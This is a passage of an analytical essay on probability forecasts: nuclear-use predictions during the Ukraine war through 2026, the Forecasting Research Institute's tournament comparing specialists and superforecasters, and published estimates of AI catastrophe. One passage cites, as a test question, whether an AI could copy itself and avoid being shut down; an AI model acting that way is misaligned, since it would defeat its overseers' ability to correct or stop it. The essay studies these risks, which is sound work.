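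A single fall in the panel's forecast does not establish predictable drift. If the forecast had halved every time the panel returned to the question, readers could have predicted the next drop. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a slightly longer series, and it asked about the coming month each time, so a shrinking time span cannot explain the changes. Its crowd forecast ended the three scoring periods at 8%, 4% and 6%, with no steady trend. Three figures are too few to rule out drift, and a falling series could also be justified. Mowshowitz, for example, expected the danger of imminent escalation to decline the longer the war went on without it.

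Samotsvety's members disagreed about what their revisions meant. Sempere felt his forecasts had risen so much between March and October that the earlier ones must have left out the chance of bad news. He suggested giving probabilities closer to 50% to allow for unknown future events. Other members replied that the March forecast had covered only that month, although the group had also presented it as a yearly rate. They also thought events might have followed one of the worst 10% to 20% of possible paths.

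The martingale rule limits how often a good forecast can rise. A forecast that starts at 1% can reach 7% at most one time in seven. If it did so more often, and 7% of those cases ended in the event, the event would happen more than 1% of the time.

In March 2022, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters put the chance of a nuclear detonation in Ukraine before 2023 at no more than 1%. In October, the site's community put it at 7%. If one well-calibrated group had made both forecasts, the chance of a rise that large would have been at most one in seven. The rise would therefore be mild evidence of poor calibration in a single group, but these forecasts came from different groups.

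The case against Samotsvety is weaker. Its estimate of the monthly risk for London rose from 0.012% to 0.019%, and a calibrated forecast could rise that much up to 63% of the time. Before the group corrected its arithmetic, the rise appeared to be about fivefold, which would happen at most 20% of the time. The members who defended the March forecast also had the better argument about time spans, because a forecast for March does not cover October. Their objection is weaker for the yearly figure, which readers could reasonably have taken as a forecast for the months ahead.

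### Threats and assessments from 2022 to 2026

Many forecasts in 2022 assumed that Putin would be most dangerous when losing. Russia's retreat from Kherson city, less than six weeks after it annexed the province, remains the closest thing to a test of this. The retreat counts against the view that any loss of annexed land would lead to nuclear use, but not against the American estimate of 50%, which was conditional on an encirclement. One Samotsvety forecaster had already noted in October that Ukraine had crossed earlier Russian "red lines" with raids into the Belgorod region and strikes on Crimea.

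American officials were calmer before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. *Russian Use of Nuclear Weapons Still Unlikely, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that May that Russian nuclear use was "very unlikely". General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed, but said that in war there was "always that possibility". The counteroffensive failed to reach the approaches to Crimea, so nobody learned what Putin would have done if it had.

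That autumn, Russian hard-liners called for a nuclear explosion in Ukraine, elsewhere in Europe or over Siberia to make the West fear Russia again. Putin did not join them, according to The Japan Times (2023). *Russia, nuclear threats, and nuclear signaling*, from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, observed that Russia's threats had by then slowed Western decisions on arms but had not stopped the deliveries. A government can therefore benefit from threats it does not intend to carry out, so the number of threats is a poor guide to the risk of nuclear use.

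The next test came in November 2024, when Biden let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles deeper into Russia. On 19 November Putin changed Russia's nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's "very existence". Stein (2024) explains in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?* that the new version requires only a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territory. It also allows nuclear use against a non-nuclear country that, like Ukraine, attacks Russia with a nuclear power's support. Russia then fired a conventionally armed Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

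US intelligence had spent seven months assessing what Russia would do if Washington relaxed the limits. "The ATACMS weren't going to change Russia's nuclear calculus," a congressional aide told Reuters, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'unlikely' to launch nuclear attack despite Putin's threats, US intelligence says*. Stein adds that Russia took no tactical weapons out of storage and that its top general told his American counterpart that Russia had planned the Oreshnik launch long before Biden's decision.

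The American assessment held up, but nearly any forecast would have. Suppose we had equally trusted two forecasters, one who gave a 50% chance of a nuclear response to the strikes and one who gave 5%. After no such response came, we would still place about a third of our trust in the first. Russia was also advancing in Ukraine at the time. Stein argues that leaders take greater risks when they fear losses than when they are making gains, so Putin's restraint in 2024 is weak evidence of how he would respond if his army collapsed.

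Russian nuclear signals continued. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling* that Putin asked officials in November 2025 for proposals on preparing nuclear tests, a week after President Donald Trump announced American testing. Desyatnikov thinks Russian threats had by then lost much of their power to influence Western policy.

Concern rose again in 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports* (2026) relayed an August Bloomberg report that more Russian officials believed Putin might at some point consider tactical nuclear weapons as a last resort, though there were no signs of preparation. Alexander Gabuev, director of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, called the risk extremely low while Russia could still escalate with conventional weapons. CBS News' *U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin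 could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions* (2026) reported that US intelligence was more concerned about NATO territory, where it thought Russia could be increasingly willing to authorise provocations. In October, Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argued that Putin wanted to coerce other countries and did not want a nuclear war.

In mid-November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. A week later Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created "situations in which Russia considers the possibility of launching a nuclear strike". *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) presented this as a warning. *Медведев* (Vedomosti, 2026), a Russian news item, led with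 his statement that Russia had had no direct need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Readers of the two headlines could have formed opposite impressions of the risk.

None of these judgments from 2026 includes a probability, so they are hard to compare with the forecasts of October 2022.

### Do near misses count as evidence?

Some officials, including Burns, believed the risk of nuclear use in autumn 2022 was real. If they were right, the episode was a near miss. The Washington Examiner's *Putin’s nuclear brinkmanship and Potemkin’s village* mentions suggestions that Burns warned his Russian counterpart of direct American military consequences. Whether a near miss should raise or lower an estimate depends on which part of the risk is in dispute. The numbers below are invented.

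| View | Chance of a serious alarm | Chance of use after an alarm | Overall chance of use | Chance of an alarm without use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms are common and dangerous | 40% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Alarms are rare and less dangerous | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Alarms are common but mostly safe | 40% | 2.5% | 1% | 39% |

An alarm that ends without nuclear use is good evidence against the second view, that no such crisis would happen, because it favours the first view over the second by 3.3 to 1. It is slight evidence for the third view, that governments would handle such a crisis safely, which it favours over the first by 1.3 to 1. If American warnings prevented a strike, the outcome is reassuring only about future crises in which somebody gives similar warnings in time.

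All of this assumes there was a serious alarm in 2022. Stein mentions unconfirmed reports that Russia moved some tactical weapons out of storage that autumn, but US officials said at the time that they saw no such preparations. Stein thinks Putin never came close to a decision. If she is right, the episode provides evidence about how Russian officers talk and how Washington reacts, but little evidence about how likely Putin was to give the order.

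People also have different evidence. Officials who read the intercepts could judge how serious they were, while the public has only journalists' accounts. Putin knows whether he considered a strike, so he may have no near miss to interpret.

People who are alive to look back will always find that no war has killed nearly everyone, however high the risk was, so some philosophers think that survivors should draw little comfort from their own survival. This hardly matters for first use in Ukraine, because almost everyone who made a forecast in 2022 would have survived a small nuclear strike there. They can treat the absence of such a strike as ordinary evidence.

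Western governments have mostly concluded that Putin bluffs. Stein warns that this conclusion will encourage them to keep calling his bluff, and that they may miss a serious threat. By her account, they have taken his threats seriously only once, when his army was in retreat.

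## Why specialists and superforecasters differ, on nuclear war and on AI

Most specialists gave no percentages for nuclear use in Ukraine, but one project in 2022 asked specialists and superforecasters the same numerical questions about nuclear war and AI. The specialists gave higher estimates for both dangers, and months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

### The same questions for both groups

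The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI and about a dozen on nuclear weapons, and the others studied biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. The participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams over four stages. Specialists and superforecasters argued with each other only in the later stages.

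The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other participants will say and score well if they get it right. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments too.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades.

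The table gives the median forecasts. The AI figures come from the institute's summary of the AI results.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

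The superforecasters' medians come from 88 people, the AI specialists' from about 30, and the nuclear specialists' from only 13.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' extinction forecasts is almost the same for both risks. The gaps arise at different steps, however. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. For nuclear war, this is about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the specialists, while for AI it is 18% and 25%. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the nuclear extinction gap comes from disagreement about the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, while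 more than four-fifths of the AI gap comes from disagreement about whether a catastrophe would happen.

The organisers also suspected that the nuclear disagreement was largely about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause it, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. A few distrusted the research because many of the scientists behind it had campaigned for arms control. Because this part of the gap concerns climate models, knowing more about Putin or deterrence would not have closed it.

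For AI, the groups also disagreed about timing. Specialists put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 35 times the superforecasters' figure (0.35% against 0.01%), but the ratio fell to 7 for a catastrophe by 2050 and to less than 6 for one by 2100. By contrast, both groups spread the risk of a nuclear catastrophe almost evenly over the century, at roughly 0.05% a year for superforecasters and 0.11% for specialists.

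Specialists and superforecasters were closest on the question most like the ones about Ukraine. Superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2024, and specialists gave 2%, though only four specialists answered. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a week after Shoigu's "dirty bomb" calls, and the scenario they mentioned most often was Russian use in Ukraine. The Swift Centre's panel had just given a 4% chance of a hostile detonation in Europe by the end of April. Some of that difference comes from the 1,000-death threshold, since a warning shot or a strike on scattered troops might kill far fewer people.

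### A larger survey of nuclear specialists

A larger survey two years later found a wider gap, which makes it less likely that the thirteen nuclear specialists were just an unusual group. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters. The specialists needed at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10%.

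Opinions varied more within each group than between the two medians. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, so a quarter of the specialists gave a probability no higher than the superforecasters' median. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the eight skilled forecasters behind Samotsvety's March 2022 forecast differed far more, with estimates of the chance of dying in London that spanned seven orders of magnitude.

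The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the tournament's forecasts. Over 21 years, it works out to about 0.05% a year, the same rate that the tournament's superforecasters gave for a nuclear catastrophe. But the tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 80 times the 10 million deaths used for the 1% forecast. The two figures agree only if nearly every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million, or if the world had become much safer by 2024. More likely, people gave similar small numbers to very different events. The specialists did give the smaller disaster a higher rate, at 0.24% a year compared with 0.11% for the larger one.

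Williams and colleagues also asked about events that might happen before 2030, and how each would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

| Event before 2030 | Chance: specialists | Chance: superforecasters | Change in catastrophe risk: specialists | Change in catastrophe risk: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4 times | 6.7 times |
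| US–Russia fighting with over 500 deaths | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| India–Pakistan fighting with over 500 deaths | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 times | No change |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Another new state acquires them | 1% | 5% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

The superforecasters thought fighting between nuclear powers was less likely than the specialists did, but they thought new countries were more likely to get the bomb. So they were not simply marking down every alarming event. The groups mostly agreed on how much each event would raise the risk relative to their starting estimates, but those starting estimates differed. Multiplying the medians suggests that after a deliberate detonation, the typical specialist would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the typical superforecaster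 at about 7%.

### Specialist knowledge and self-selection

Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain why the specialists are more worried, because nuclear specialists were no more worried about nuclear war than specialists in other subjects. In the tournament, the 45 specialists from other fields put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 8%, the same as the nuclear specialists. The public, who presumably knew least, put it at 10%. Similarly, in a small 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 11 nuclear specialists gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and 23 non-specialists gave 30%.

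The 2024 data don't support this explanation either. Specialists with more years in the field did not give significantly different forecasts. The two groups also did not differ significantly on whether deterrence is fragile or whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, the sort of question on which Scoblic had disagreed with Samotsvety.

Specialists such as Podvig and British Pugwash played down the risk in October 2022, the same month that Samotsvety's generalists put the risk at 16% for the following year. Knowledge may matter more in estimating extinction. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction at 0.55%, compared with 0.19% for specialists in other fields, and they had probably read more about nuclear winter.

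A less flattering explanation is self-selection. People who think AI might kill everyone have a good reason to study it and to volunteer for a tournament about existential risks. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the specialists who finished may have been even more unusual. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests a general tendency to worry, which would explain why specialists in other fields matched the nuclear specialists.

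Self-selection through this movement explains the AI figures better than the nuclear ones. Toby Ord, one of its best-known philosophers, had put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% for AI but only 0.1% for nuclear war. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, even though extinction is a narrower event than existential catastrophe. The 2024 survey still found a fivefold gap between specialists and superforecasters, although it recruited much more broadly. Its organisers wrote directly to 514 specialists, advertised through professional networks, and asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them and two who would not.

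No survey can correct for who enters the profession. Somebody who thinks nuclear war is practically impossible is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it. Superforecasters are also selected, for their accuracy on short-range questions where the dramatic outcome usually does not happen.

Being good at forecasting does not by itself lead people to low estimates of AI risk. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked how to interpret the tournament when Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record, seemed to give AI catastrophe much higher odds. Another reader noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done well in a public forecasting contest two years running and were both more worried about AI than the average superforecaster, but warned that this was a tiny sample from one community. Even this small sample shows that "superforecasters think the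 risk is low" is true of a particular set of superforecasters, not of skilled forecasters in general.

### Incentives and effort

Specialists may also have a reason to sound alarmed, since a frightening subject attracts attention and funding. Williams and colleagues found that specialists in advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts and those in government lower ones, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. They also tested whether specialists exaggerate the importance of their own region. Specialists who chose to answer questions on Korea gave it a 28% chance of being the main cause of any nuclear catastrophe, while other specialists gave it 20%. The differences for the other three regions were not significant. Exaggeration of this size would explain very little of a fivefold gap.

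Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in 2045 would also make extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The second is better evidence, though of a fairly common bias, since people often assume that others share their opinions. Events before 2100 are just as unlikely to show that a superforecaster's estimate is too low. Years of being scored on questions about unlikely events could even teach forecasters to go lower than they should, because the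 lowest forecast scores best whenever the event doesn't happen.

In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of each group, the median estimates for AI catastrophe by 2100 were 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists, so most of the gap between the groups disappears. This is weak evidence, however, because the top fifth of the AI specialists was only five people. The superforecasters also scored better because they were good at predicting one another, which is easier in a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts.

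The 2024 survey gave mixed results on the same test, so reciprocal scoring does not settle which group to trust. The third of specialists who were worst at guessing their colleagues' median forecast for nuclear catastrophe themselves had a median forecast of 25%, while the best third had a median of 2%. But specialists who were better at guessing their colleagues' views on nearer events tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

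Superforecasters also spent more time on the 2024 survey, with a median of about 13 hours compared with 7.5 for specialists. Hasty estimates of tiny probabilities can be very unstable. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees expected the wording to have affected the tournament's participants much less, but agreed that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities.

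Unequal effort better explains why the two groups failed to converge than why they disagreed in the first place. Tournament participants recalled losing motivation as the months passed. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another said that by the time the two groups met, nobody had to post in the forums. When AI specialists later spent a median of 31 hours on one question, their estimates stayed high.

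### Base rates and the first test of accuracy

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate. For nuclear catastrophe, the tournament's participants most often set that rate at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted those bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team wrote that such choices changed the answer by "an order of magnitude, or even more". AI had no history of disasters to count, and starting from the past mostly meant expecting the future to look much like it.

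By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields, and both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the average participant did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the existing trend. This supports the superforecasters' habit of relying on past patterns, at least for slow-moving subjects and for unlikely events over a few years.

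AI was the big exception. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
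| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four results favours the specialists by a likelihood ratio of between 2.2 and 3.7. The combined evidence is considerably weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying them, because the results were not independent. The same general improvement in language models contributed to all four.

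On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. In both fields the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, which helps to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

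The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy, as they had hoped, to decide whose long-range estimates to believe. But accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, few of which had much to do with catastrophes, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress do not directly support their forecasts of AI catastrophe, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think it will be safe. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the expected pace of progress matters. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070, and to estimate the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 in that case.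 The superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% and the specialists' from 2% to 6%, so the gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold.

When the condition was instead a year in which the world economy grew at least 15% beyond its previous peak, the specialists said 3% and the superforecasters again said 1%. If the two groups agreed about the arrival of powerful AI, their disagreement would therefore shrink by between a fifth and a half on a logarithmic scale.

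### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up on AI alone, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how opinion divides among specialists generally.

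The two camps estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the worried camp's median had moved from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. They persuaded each other even less than these small changes suggest. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

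Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The organisers therefore looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) that would resolve by 2030. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might name an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2% and give it a 20% chance of happening. If the event does not happen, their estimate should rise to 29.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25% (20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7%).

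The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The small effect is not very surprising, because the two camps mostly agreed about the near future. Each camp's present estimate is already an average of what it would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance it gives each answer. If both camps give "yes" the same chance, they should expect the gap between them after the answer to be, on average, at least as large as it is today. A question can be expected to bring them closer only if their predictions on it differ. In the tournament, the participants most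 and least worried about AI had already agreed closely on 45 shorter-range indicators.

The two camps agreed on more of the distant future than their headline forecasts imply. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried camp 88%, that AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried camp 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the worried camp expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

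The two camps reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried camp thought of the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are a kind of base rate, one drawn from human history and the other from encounters between species, so specialists use base rates as superforecasters do. The worried camp was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated in real systems.

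Even the sceptics thought the risk was too large to ignore. One saw no reason to treat a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". In the earlier tournament, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among the risks.

For both camps, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the main reason is sensible, since people whose judgement you trust have probably learned something if they become more worried. Relying on peers also means that the forecasts within a camp are not independent, so eleven similar estimates are much weaker evidence than they would be if eleven people had reached them separately.

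## How much weight AI catastrophe estimates deserve

Recent estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a computer scientist) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which implies that humanity's survival is ten times less likely than the 99.9% figure does.

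Several of the newest figures date from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar warnings from other insiders. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

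Other well-known estimates are vaguer about the event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said 10% to 20% in August 2026. He also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

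The most quoted survey is three years old. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the one in that survey. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk put the original question to 241 AI models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own.

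| Who gave the estimate | Event | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, in Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same survey, another question | An outcome as bad as extinction | None | AI outperforms people at all tasks | 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| 241 language models, in Kauk | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 10% |
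| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | AI goes "unimpeded" | Median in the 40–60% band |
| Delphi panel of 272 experts | Harm on the scale of 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, from one type of AI risk | 2025 to 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 types |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None stated | None stated | At least 10% |
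| Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None stated | None stated | 10% to 25% |

The table omits superforecasters because their best-known figures come from the 2022 tournament, which took place before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance. Shendruk notes that nobody has since repeated the tournament on the same scale.

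### Four estimates of about 10%

The estimates from Hubinger, the Delphi panel, the language models and many of the AI researchers were all about 10%, but they were estimates of different things, so their similarity does not show agreement.

The Delphi panel's threshold is by far the lowest. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, while Hubinger meant the death of everyone. The panel also estimated each type of risk separately. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The types overlap, so the experts' estimates don't imply 85%, but finding that figure absurd is a reason to doubt some of the 10% estimates.

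The question's format may have raised the panel's answers. MIT FutureTech, which published the results, explains that each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no opinion who split the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, an ignorance prior like the one Scoblic and Samotsvety argued about. The averages Scribner charts range from 12.8% to 21.5%, suspiciously close to an even split.

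The estimates also cover different time spans. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year at a constant risk, whereas 10% by 2100 would be 0.14% a year. His total is about 26 times the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, but his yearly rate is more than 200 times theirs. Shendruk quotes "within the next decade" correctly but then inadvertently describes the estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which more than doubles the yearly risk. Her article attacks such numbers, so people who want to sound the alarm are not the only ones who exaggerate them.

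Like the American estimate for Kherson, some of these figures depend on conditions that readers easily miss. The 38% of researchers who gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction were asked to assume that AI would outperform people at all tasks. Someone who thinks such AI has a 60% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of leading to disaster if it does, puts the overall risk from it at 6%. The Delphi panel assumed that governments and organisations would carry on as they do now. A string of serious accidents would probably prompt a response, so the panel's figures are warnings about inaction more than predictions.

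Small changes in a question or its audience can also change the estimates. The Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers', though the questions were almost the same. People who choose to come and hear about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the study lists this self-selection as one of several likely reasons for the gap. Others include the added word "unimpeded", the answer bands and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring as general weaknesses of expert surveys, and all three could have affected this comparison.

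The researchers' 5% and 16.2% come from pooling the same 1,321 answers in different ways. The 16.2% mean is about three times the 5% median because a minority gave very high answers. The geometric mean of odds is undefined for this survey because the answers include both 0%, which would force the pooled estimate to 0%, and 100%, which would force it to 100%.

The language models' estimates vary much less. The middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. But the 241 models' estimates are not independent. The models were trained on much the same text, which probably included the surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training.

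One of Kauk's results is harder to explain in this way. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. More capable models might estimate the danger more accurately, or they might just reflect more of the literature on AI risk, whose writers are mostly worried. The price comparison can't show which explanation is right.

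### What insiders know, and their records

Hubinger works at a company that has models the public has not seen. He is in a similar position to the officials who read the Russian intercepts in 2022, and outsiders can't check his reasons any better than they could check the intelligence agencies'. Shendruk suspects that somebody profits from the alarm. Coxon claimed the opposite, that senior people soften their wording in public to sound sensible. Either could be true of particular people, but we can't infer the probability of catastrophe from either.

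Inside knowledge should help most with predicting how capable the next models will be. It helps less with predicting whether those models would cause a catastrophe, because nobody inside the companies has seen that happen either. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where it would lead if AI systems designed better AI systems, which in turn designed better ones. If he is right, an insider may know a good deal about when this process could start but very little about how it would end.

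Among the four sources of the 10% figures, AI researchers have the longest record, and it is poor. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has run the researcher survey four times, most recently in 2024. The median researcher in the 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The paper on the 2023 survey had already reported signs that its respondents were not accurate forecasters.

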